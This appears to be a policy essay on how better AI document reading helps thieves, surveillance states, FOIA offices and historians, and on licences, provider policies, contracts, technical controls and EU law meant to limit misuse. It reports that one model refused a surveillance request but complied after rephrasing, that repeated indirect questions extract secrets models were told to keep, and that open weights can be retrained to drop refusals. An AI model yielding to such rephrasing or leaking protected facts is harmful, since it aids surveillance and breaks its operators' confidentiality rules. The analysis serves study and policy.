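Criminals also use AI to sort what they have stolen. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The model extracted thousands of records from the stolen data, including medical and financial ones. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out ransom demands, which mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Without AI, someone would have had to read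 the files to learn which ones could hurt the victim most.

Attackers have since worked on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group whose methods fit Russian state espionage used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work as suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters reached the data of about 200 organisations through one software supplier.

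These are confirmed cases of AI turning stolen material into something criminals can use, but they are weaker evidence about reading page images, because much of the material came from mailboxes and databases, where the text was already digital. The cases also aren't typical, since Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones.

### States that need fewer analysts

The labour of reading documents has limited government surveillance as well as theft. Anthropic describes an intelligence operation that monitors religious groups and that it believes is linked to the Chinese state. A single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and private citizens, and its files recorded birth dates, immigration dates and anything that might be used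 as leverage.

Other Chinese police and security offices in the same report described their purpose as "stability maintenance". For example, one user had the model name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions or monitoring their movements. The model refused an early request but complied after the user rephrased it.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the operator had the warrant check removed from the component that writes the dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian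 security services. Anthropic's ban ended the design work, but it did not stop the surveillance because the platform runs on local models.

Few of these operations depended on reading scans; they worked mainly with social media posts, news articles and phone records. In one exception, an Iranian user designed parts of a domestic surveillance system that combines phone identifiers with automatic licence-plate recognition. Licence plates are easy for OCR to read because they are short and printed in a standard typeface, and police forces have used software to read them for decades. But a government can now more easily connect each plate to everything else it knows about the driver.

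### Readers who benefit

The ability to read millions of pages also helps people with good reasons to read them. The Uruguayan dictatorship's archive has more than three million microfilmed pages, which would take one person about 25 years to read at a minute a page. That is too long for families looking for the disappeared, and in their case the difficulty of reading the archive mainly protects the officials who wrote it.

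Blind people benefit more directly. A screen reader, which reads text aloud, can't read a scanned letter until OCR turns the image into text. Better systems also recover the layout of a table, so the listener can tell which amount belongs to which month. Accuracy matters especially to blind people because they usually can't check a doubtful figure against the page.

AI is starting to make even texts written in cipher readable. In October 2026, the news agency AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that an engineer using GPT-6 Astra had decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The correspondents are long dead, so decoding the letter helps historians without violating anyone's privacy.

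Better reading can also protect people. Before an agency releases a file, someone has to find every name, address and diagnosis that the public shouldn't see. Software that misses few of them prevents leaks, but the same capability can be used to find names in a stolen archive.

### AI that decides what to black out

US agencies have a strong reason to automate this work. They received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade ago. The law requires an answer within 20 days, but the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. AI is also increasing the number of requests. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, estimates that at least 29% of the requests the department received in July 2026 were written partly or entirely by AI, according to Newsroom America.

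Several US departments use AI for redaction or plan to, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department uses one from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses one from Veritone. The government says it aims to reduce processing times significantly. Customs officers will still make the final decision on each redaction, according to *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (24matins, 2026).

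HHS has published the most detail about its pilot, which it says will support "Radical Transparency" by releasing records faster. Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reports that the department wants a more efficient and responsive programme. The system searches for records, removes duplicates, proposes redactions and gives a reason for each. In one test, it processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. On the pages people checked by hand, it left no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers visible.

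HHS doesn't say how many pages people checked to get this perfect result. If they checked 100 random pages, the tool could have missed something on up to 3% of all the pages, or nearly 400. A tool that blacked out every word would also get a perfect result. The department gives an overall error rate of less than 5% without defining an error or separating missed names from unnecessary redactions. If 5% of the redactions were unnecessary, then in this test the tool hid about 7,400 passages that the public was entitled to read.

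Human reviewers should catch such mistakes, but careful review would use up much of the time saved. Checking all 148,813 redactions at five seconds each would take about 207 hours, and just reading the 13,089 pages at a minute each would take about 218. Redacting by hand is slower than reading, so HHS would still save time, though much less than the eight-hour machine run suggests.

Cuillier warned that AI redaction could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". This concern applies even if the tool reads documents accurately. If an agency instructs it to treat every internal disagreement as exempt from disclosure, a more accurate tool will find and redact more of them. A requester who sees only blacked-out text can't tell whether the tool made a mistake or followed a bad instruction.

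The release of the Epstein files, the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, shows that an agency can redact both too much and too little. Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions", while the same release exposed information about victims. Yildirim doesn't attribute those failures to AI. A more accurate tool could serve both privacy and openness by missing fewer names and making fewer needless redactions, provided that the agency measures both errors and writes narrow instructions.

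Adam Marshall has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, he suggests deciding where to use AI by grading each step in handling a request by the probability and severity of harm. Acknowledging a request or removing duplicates is low risk, while the decisions at the core of the law are high risk. He would also test whether a tool gets more releasable information to the public sooner. A subcommittee of the government's FOIA advisers called for guidance on AI in 2024, but the Justice Department has not issued it, so each agency can choose its own measure of success.

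### What better reading adds to tools that already work

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the harm people cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it. The term can also describe the extra harm from replacing an old document reader with a better one, which looks small for the best-documented thefts. Ordinary OCR was enough for SparkCat's makers because a screenshot contains clean, typed words. If their software already found 95% of the recovery phrases, a perfect reader would find only about 5% more. The small gain from Yuan and colleagues' decoding method would hardly matter to them.

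The main obstacle for attackers who steal email is getting into the mailbox. The text there is already digital, so a model that judges which messages are important helps them more than one that reads faint print. The same is true for a government with direct access to phone records.

Better reading adds most where the old tools fail, as with handwriting, microfilm and photographs of paper. On the Uruguayan archive, the best vision-language model reproduced 85.4% of key items exactly, against 59.0% for the best traditional program. If those rates apply to a person's name and the errors are independent, the chance that an exact search finds someone who appears $m$ times is

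$$P=1-(1-r)^m$$

where $r$ is the share of items that the system reproduces exactly.

| Times the name appears | Traditional OCR | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 85.4% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.99% |

Errors on the same bad microfilm probably aren't independent, so the real chances of finding a repeated name are lower. Still, a prominent activist who appears on many pages was already easy to find with the old software. The better model helps most in finding people who are named only once, such as a neighbour who gave a statement or a prisoner who is never mentioned again. A historian could use it to identify a forgotten victim, and a former officer with a copy of the archive could use it to find a witness.

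## What usage restrictions can and cannot prevent

Usage restrictions, the other safeguard that Yuan and colleagues recommend, are meant for people who have no reason to care about accuracy tests in the target domain, such as a former officer searching a copied archive for a witness. But a restriction works only if it blocks the misuse outright or if someone notices the breach and can act on it.

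| Restriction | Who sets it | Who can detect a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a model or dataset | The developer or owner | Almost nobody, if the user runs a private copy | The owner can end the licence or sue |
| Provider policy | The company that runs the model | The company, from the requests it receives | It can block requests or close the account |
| Customer contract | The supplier and the customer | Whoever holds the logs or has a right to audit them | Either side can end the contract or claim damages |
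| Technical control | Whoever runs the system | The operator, from logs and failed attempts | The software blocks the action |

### The licences behind VRCD

Anyone who uses VRCD, Yuan and colleagues' decoding method, and follows their advice will have very little to comply with. The licences for LaViDa's code (Apache 2.0) and its language model, LLaDA (MIT), require people who redistribute the software to keep its legal notices, but do not forbid any uses.

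The LaViDa model has no stated licence. In principle, this restricts use more than a licence would, because copyright law generally reserves any right the owner hasn't granted. A hospital's lawyers might object to using the model, but the lack of a licence wouldn't deter a thief. A careful user could also switch to MMaDA, another model whose results VRCD usually improved, because its MIT licence allows any use.

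The terms of the DocVQA test set don't rule out harmful uses either. A public copy of the dataset lists an Apache 2.0 licence, but according to the official page, the images come from the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco. The host of a copy can't license rights that belong to someone else, so the listed licence may not determine how people may use the pages. People can also run VRCD without the dataset.

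Of the items Yuan and colleagues list, GPT-5.6 has the clearest limits on harmful use, set by OpenAI's terms. But they used GPT-5.6 only to grade answers on two extra tests, and people can read documents with VRCD without it.

VRCD has no built-in way to enforce usage restrictions. It needs the model's attention weights, which companies selling access to closed models don't normally share with customers. Outside users can therefore run VRCD only on a model they can download, where no provider sees their requests. Yuan and colleagues published their code and ran some of the experiments on RTX 4090 cards, which are sold for gaming computers. They could have banned surveillance in the code's licence, but the paper also gives the formulas and the full procedure, and copyright doesn't stop a programmer from using those to write a new version.

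### Licences that ban harmful uses

Some developers write such bans into a model's licence. A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, lets people download, change and share a model but forbids a list of uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL in 2022. Several of the licence's bans could apply to document reading. Users may not use the model to make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights or to interpret medical results. They also may not use it to produce information for policing, immigration or asylum decisions, such as a prediction of fraud based on links between statements in documents.

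Advocates of open source object that a model whose licence restricts its use isn't open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept limits on fields of use. A company that combines several models may also have to comply with several different lists of restrictions.

The wording can also restrict people it wasn't meant to restrict. A refugee charity that uses BLOOM to organise a client's asylum papers is producing information for an asylum process, so it may be in breach. A clinic can't easily tell whether copying blood test results from a scan into a table counts as interpreting them.

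Enforcement is a bigger problem because the owner has to find out what someone is doing on a private computer and then pay for a lawsuit. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an automated process. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, not someone who got the model from a third party.

A RAIL could still influence hospitals and insurers, which have reputations to lose and lawyers who read licences. It would do little to stop a blackmailer. It wouldn't apply to VRCD, because Yuan and colleagues distribute only code. A RAIL on LaViDa's weights would no longer restrict a user who switched to a different model.

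### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prohibit

A company that runs a model on its own servers is better placed to enforce usage restrictions because it receives every request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans some uses for everyone and sets extra requirements for uses with a high risk of harm to individuals, and a Safeguards Team monitors for violations. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains when the extra requirements apply. OpenAI's general rule on decisions is in its *Usage Policies* (2025), and its rule on surveillance is in its published principles for national security work. Google's rules are in its prohibited use policy for generative AI, as of December 2024.

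| Company | High-stakes decisions | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Human-in-the-loop oversight" and disclosure of AI use, if the output is consumer-facing | Restricts "surveillance, tracking, profiling, and biometric monitoring" |
| OpenAI | No automation in sensitive areas "without human review" | No support for "mass domestic surveillance" |
| Google | Human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights, in areas such as healthcare and finance | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent |

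All three companies want a person involved in serious decisions, but Anthropic's requirement doesn't cover business-to-business uses. If a bank buys a payslip reader for its own loan officers, the applicant never sees the output, so the requirement doesn't seem to apply, even though the applicant is the one who loses the loan if the system misreads a figure.

OpenAI's rule covers more cases but is easy to satisfy. It lists migration among the sensitive areas, and OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* repeats the ban on automated migration decisions for its agents. The British Home Office's asylum summaries appear to comply because a caseworker makes each decision. The rule is about who decides, so the summaries can comply even though 22% of those in a sample failed the ministry's own checks. Human review also isn't necessarily careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people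 caught only 31% of one kind of error even with the source in front of them.

The rules on surveillance are more specific about the work that better document reading makes easier. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to compile personal information into profiles based on sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. That would cover a stranger who builds a file on someone from scattered court records. OpenAI's ban for governments covers only mass domestic surveillance, which leaves out foreigners and individual targets.

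Even a clear rule is hard to apply, because the provider can't see why a user makes a request. A historian and a secret police officer could both upload a thousand letters and ask for every name and date. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone misusing documents, and the provider's software flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million accounts, it flags 90 misusers and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A provider that closed every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers, so someone has to investigate, and the misuse continues in the meantime. A banned user can open another account or switch to a model that runs on a private computer.

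### Telling a model to keep a secret

An institution may also want to restrict what a model reveals to authorized users. The easiest way is to write the rule into the model's instructions. *Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested how well this works for questions about documents.

The researchers started with 90 long reports, mostly about business, finance and industry. GPT-5.2 proposed facts that a company might want to keep confidential, and 635 remained after filtering. For each fact, the researchers extracted the pages containing the evidence, plus two pages on either side, and added the rule "Do not disclose" followed by a description of the fact. They tested the rule with 443 direct questions, which asked for the secret outright, and 698 indirect questions, which asked for a summary of a topic and were worded so that a complete answer would have to include the secret. The model was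 supposed to answer the rest of the question and leave the secret out.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer revealed the secret. It also scored the answers to indirect questions for faithfulness, the share of permitted key points each covered. In a check of 100 faithfulness judgements, 93% matched those of human annotators.

The table shows the share of answers from the three reasoning models that leaked the secret. The models received either page images or the output of an OCR system, which supplied the text, tables and pictures separately.

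| Model | Direct, page images | Direct, extracted text | Indirect, page images | Indirect, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.1% | 11.5% | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 11.5% | 14.2% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.4% | 28.7% | 46.8% | 37.4% |

All three models leaked the secret more often when the question was indirect. The three models without a reasoning mode did even worse, and when given page images, they leaked it in 64.6% to 93.5% of their answers to indirect questions. Newer models may be more careful.

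The rule is hard to follow when a confidential figure can be calculated from other information in the file. In one example, a company's report gives total revenue in the text and each region's share in a pie chart, and the rule forbids disclosing revenue from the Middle East. GPT-5.2 multiplied the total by the percentage in the chart and disclosed the result. Deleting the confidential figure from the file wouldn't have helped, because the file never contained it.

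Jang and colleagues conclude that extracted text frequently increases leakage. They call this the OCR paradox, because a model that reads a document more clearly is better able to identify what it should conceal. The evidence for this is thin in GPT-5.2, Qwen and Gemini. Extracted text raised leakage by about three points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen on direct questions, but made almost no difference to either on indirect questions. Gemini leaked less with extracted text on both kinds of question.

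The results still weakly support the explanation. Without any secrecy rule, extracted text made GPT-5.2 and Qwen more faithful on indirect questions and Gemini less faithful. Leakage therefore moved in the same direction as answer quality, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The leakage rates also shouldn't be read as forecasts for an ordinary office. The researchers wrote every indirect question to draw out a secret, and most real questions wouldn't. The rates are more relevant to a user who is deliberately fishing. If each attempt had an independent 25.7% chance of success, three differently worded questions would succeed with probability

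$$1-(1-0.257)^3=59\%$$

Some secrets are easier to extract than others, so real attempts aren't independent, but a user who can keep asking has a clearly better chance of getting around the rule.

In Jang and colleagues' remedy, Decompose–Verify–Aggregate (DVA), the model breaks its planned answer into separate facts, checks each against the rule, and writes the final answer from those that pass. They compared DVA with asking the model to reason step by step and with asking it to revise its first answer. The table shows leakage on indirect questions, and its last column shows faithfulness for Gemini 3 Flash.

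| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL Instruct | Mistral Large | Faithfulness, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 64.6% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 69.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 51.0% | 50.6% | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| Revision | 38.8% | 44.5% | 41.9% | 66.9% |
| DVA | 30.5% | 24.5% | 41.6% | 55.8% |

DVA reduced leakage the most, but on Mistral it was no better than revision. On Gemini, it leaked 8.3 points less than revision but was 11.1 points less faithful, so it also removed a lot of harmless information. Its responses averaged 936 tokens, about two and a half times as long as those with the rule alone.

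Checking facts one at a time can miss what they reveal together. In an example from Jang and colleagues, DVA withheld a president's approval rating of 37% but reported that 59% of people disapproved. A reader could work out that approval was at most 41%.

Leakage was 25% to 42% even under the best method, so a written instruction cannot replace keeping confidential pages away from the model. Jang and colleagues point out that masking pages by hand is impractical when the rules keep changing. That is true for a company with different rules for each investor, but a clinic that never wants its billing staff to see diagnoses can remove the pages that contain them once.

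### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier has more leverage under a contract than under a licence, because it knows the customer and can stop the service. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this leverage against a customer that could retaliate.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this prohibition was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Software on the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic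 had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that a promise to obey the law isn't enough because AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare.

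The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. WFMD reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the Pentagon would do than about who had the right to forbid it. The Pentagon had a reasonable case on that point, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But Anthropic was worried about surveillance that is lawful only because legislators have not yet banned it, and "all lawful uses" offers no protection against that.

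Anthropic gave its final refusal on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, though she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label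 on Anthropic*).

The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic still had. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority in Washington was more concerned with future versions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. A written limit thus contributed to a finding of security risk because Anthropic might later build it into the software.

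Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

For now, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.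 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would bar the government from designating a US company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. As worded, the bill would amend the law at issue in the California case, so it might not affect the designation that still stands.

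The contract let Anthropic refuse to sell on terms it disliked, though refusing hurt the company badly. It gave nobody outside the Pentagon a way to check whether the military respected the limits while they were in force, and it doesn't bind other suppliers. OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI criticises competitors for relying mainly on usage policies and says its agreement has more safeguards. Those safeguards will do more than Anthropic's did only if OpenAI can see what the military does with its models or build in limits that the military can't remove.

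Most customers have much less power over their suppliers than the Pentagon does. A clinic that depends on a supplier's document reader can't punish the supplier for enforcing its terms, so the clinic is more likely to comply with the contract, provided the supplier has the right to inspect the logs.

### Controls on the documents themselves

Technical controls don't depend on users keeping their promises. Suppose a benefits office holds 100,000 scanned claim files, and each caseworker needs about 40 of them a day.

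Access control limits which files a person can open and how many. If the software limits each account to 60 files a day, a thief with one caseworker's password would need 1,667 days to copy everything. The cap restores some of the delay that slow reading used to cause. But 60 files a day is enough for a caseworker who wants to look up a former partner, and an administrator who can raise the cap isn't bound by it.

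Logging records who opened which file and when. It prevents nothing directly, but it may deter people who expect someone to read the log. If auditors check a random 1% of entries and recognise every improper one, the chance that they catch a person who made $m$ improper searches is

$$1-0.99^m$$

If an office checks 1% of searches at random, it has an 87% chance of checking at least one of a caseworker's 200 improper searches, but only a 5% chance if there are five. Random checks are therefore more likely to expose bulk copying than a caseworker who looks up a few acquaintances. The office can improve the odds by checking every search for a colleague, a neighbour or a public figure. Even then, an improper search may look like a proper one if the caseworker has a plausible reason to open the file.

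Retention limits reduce the number of pages an intruder can steal. If an office scans 1,000 pages a day and deletes the images and transcripts after 30 days, an intruder finds 30,000 pages instead of the 365,000 that would accumulate in a year. The limit doesn't affect copies that someone has already taken, and it helps little if the same pages remain in another archive. It can also hurt the claimants it is meant to protect, because someone who discovers a misread income figure after two months may need the deleted scan to prove the mistake.

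If the office runs the model on its own computers, the supplier never receives the files, so it can't lose them, keep them or train on them. But the supplier also can't notice if the office starts to compile profiles of claimants, and, as with the Malian surveillance platform, a ban can't switch off a local model. If the model has open weights, the operator can also remove any limits the developer trained into it by retraining it to stop refusing requests.

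These controls can work against each other. A supplier that immediately deletes every request protects the documents but also destroys the evidence it would need to detect misuse. If a log stores the extracted text along with each search, it becomes a second copy of the files that is easier to search than the originals. The office can avoid this by logging only the user, the file number and the time, and by giving the log to someone who has no access to the files.

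## What the law requires for sensitive document analysis

A benefits office can drop its own limits on access unless a law requires it to keep them. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates systems that read documents for certain purposes, and data-protection law regulates what organisations do with personal information. US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum. All three require some form of testing or restriction, but the strictest rules often don't cover tools that only read documents.

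### When a document reader is high-risk

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and a stand-alone system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, not its technology. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes. Those most relevant to documents are:

- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
- evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions
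- helping judges to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case
- deciding who can receive essential public benefits, including healthcare
- evaluating people's creditworthiness

The same model can therefore be high-risk in an asylum office but not in a library. A pharmacy's prescription reader isn't on the list, so it would be high-risk only under separate rules for regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

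A system's intended purpose depends on how its provider, the company that develops and supplies it, describes it in manuals, advertising and contracts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is offering it for those uses too. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has to state the same limits everywhere, which gives usage restrictions a legal function they lack in most software licences.

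A customer who ignores those limits can take on the provider's duties. If an immigration authority buys a tool for searching slide decks and uses it to check dates in asylum files, it has changed the tool's intended purpose and may legally become the provider of a high-risk system.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

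### Three tools and one asylum file

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list. A provider can claim the exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work before an assessment, improves finished human work, or compares completed decisions with past patterns. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life such as health, reliability or behaviour.

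An asylum authority might use a tool to sort an applicant's birth certificate, medical letter and newspaper cutting. In a similar example from the European Commission, a system scans visa files, converts them to text for indexing, puts each document in a fixed folder and marks exact duplicates. This qualifies for the exemption because it is a narrow procedural task. The system would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as more useful or suggested what the official should do next.

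A second tool assesses whether the birth certificate is authentic and whether the applicant's story is plausible. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists this use as high-risk because the examiner relies on the result to decide whether the applicant qualifies.

The AI Act Service Desk treats a transcription tool's work as preparatory, and therefore exempt, if the tool only transcribes or translates the interview or writes a neutral summary. The tool loses the exemption if it assesses credibility, links the applicant's statements to the legal criteria, or adds anything the applicant didn't state.

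The ban on additions is a problem for generative models, because a hallucination in a summary is an addition. If the ban covers every accidental invention, few of these tools can safely claim the exemption. But the Act's focus on intended purpose supports a narrower reading, in which the ban covers only what the provider designed the tool to do, and a tool that invents facts can still qualify. If the Act applied in the UK, the Home Office's asylum summaries would probably qualify, despite their failures in the ministry's own checks.

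Another exempt tool highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and earlier statements. If a document reader misreads "12 March" as "17 March" in the earlier statement, the tool will highlight a contradiction that the applicant never made.

The European Commission treats components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system, so providers can't avoid the duties by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, a transcription tool that feeds text into a credibility checker gets the same classification as the checker, even if the tool would be exempt on its own.

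### Reading and judging in other offices

The draft guidelines draw a similar line for police, courts and benefits offices. The table gives examples from the European Commission.

| Setting | Outside the high-risk rules or exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | Extracting, translating and searching text | Detecting forged signatures |
| Court | Building a timeline from the evidence | Suggesting how precedents apply to the facts |
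| Public benefits | Summarising medical reports for a case handler | Flagging suspicious claims for investigation |

This line makes sense if the main worry is machines making judgements, but it leaves much of the risk from misreading unaddressed. The Commission acknowledges that mistakes in a court transcript may affect fundamental rights, yet it places transcription outside the high-risk category. A summary of a medical report can omit the diagnosis that entitles someone to a benefit. Such a summary is exempt on the assumption that the case handler will review the relevant information in the report itself, but a handler with a heavy caseload may read only the summary.

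Human involvement doesn't take a system off the Annex III list, but it can help a provider show that the system's task is only preparatory. The exemption for medical summaries therefore relies on human checking, which automation bias can weaken.

The provider of an exempt system must still document its reasons for considering the system exempt before supplying it, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, shortened the database entry and removed the summary of those reasons. Entries for police and migration systems go into a section that the public can't see. An asylum lawyer who suspects that a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption therefore has little public information for checking the claim.

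### Testing and restrictions as legal duties

For high-risk systems, the Act requires much of what Yuan and colleagues asked for. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use training and test data that suit the purpose and the setting |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, recognise automation bias and override the output |
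| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it |

Articles 10 and 15 correspond to testing in the target domain. The provider of a system that assesses handwritten birth certificates from ten countries couldn't meet Article 10 with only clean, printed pages in English. Article 26 corresponds to usage restrictions, because it requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions.

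Article 15 doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify a metric for document reading, so a provider could report a low character error rate even if its system makes mistakes in critical fields. Technical standards are meant to give providers more concrete ways to comply, but they are late.

Article 26 also doesn't expressly require an office to test the system on its own files before using it. The office has to monitor the system and make sure any input it controls is relevant and representative. If the office's files are more damaged than the provider's test pages, it may find out only after the first wrong decisions.

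### Duties that start in December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. In the amending regulation, the EU attributes the postponement to delays in writing the standards and setting up national authorities.

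Many systems will have longer to comply, because a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully supplied at least one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. The exemption generally has no end date, so a bank could keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system that reads payslips. But systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged, so an asylum authority that launched one in November 2027 would have more than two and a half years.

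### Data protection already applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation may process this data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

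Medical files contain special categories of personal data, and a bank statement can too if it shows a payment to a trade union or a fertility clinic. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information revealing such facts indirectly can also be protected as special category data. A lender that needs only an applicant's salary should therefore extract only the salary. Transcribing every line of the statement collects sensitive facts that the lender has no reason to hold, and a more accurate system collects more of them.

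The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them or a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses special categories of data.

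A solely automated decision can include a machine's reading of a document. Suppose a bank's software copies the monthly income from a loan applicant's payslip and rejects anyone who earns less than €2,000. If it reads €2,400 as €1,400 and nobody looks at the payslip, the misreading and the rejection are part of the same automated decision. If a loan officer compares the figure with the payslip and has the authority to change the outcome, the decision is no longer solely automated. If the officer approves whatever is on the screen, the decision probably still counts as solely automated, because European regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

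The case is harder when an officer makes the final decision but relies heavily on the machine. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lawyer could argue the same about a document reader's output. The argument seems weak if the reader only copies an income figure, because the score in *SCHUFA* was a prediction about a person's behaviour. It is stronger if the reader also rates the applicant's income as unstable.

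Even when a person makes the decision, the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have mistakes corrected, though the right to correction helps only those who find out about the misreading.

Data protection law can also hinder testing. An authority might want to check whether a document reader misreads the names of one ethnic group more often than others, which means processing data on ethnicity. The amended AI Act allows this to detect and correct bias, but not to test accuracy in general, and only if synthetic or anonymised data won't suffice. Access to the data must be restricted, and the data must be deleted afterwards. The tester must also keep it from other parties, which could make an independent audit difficult.

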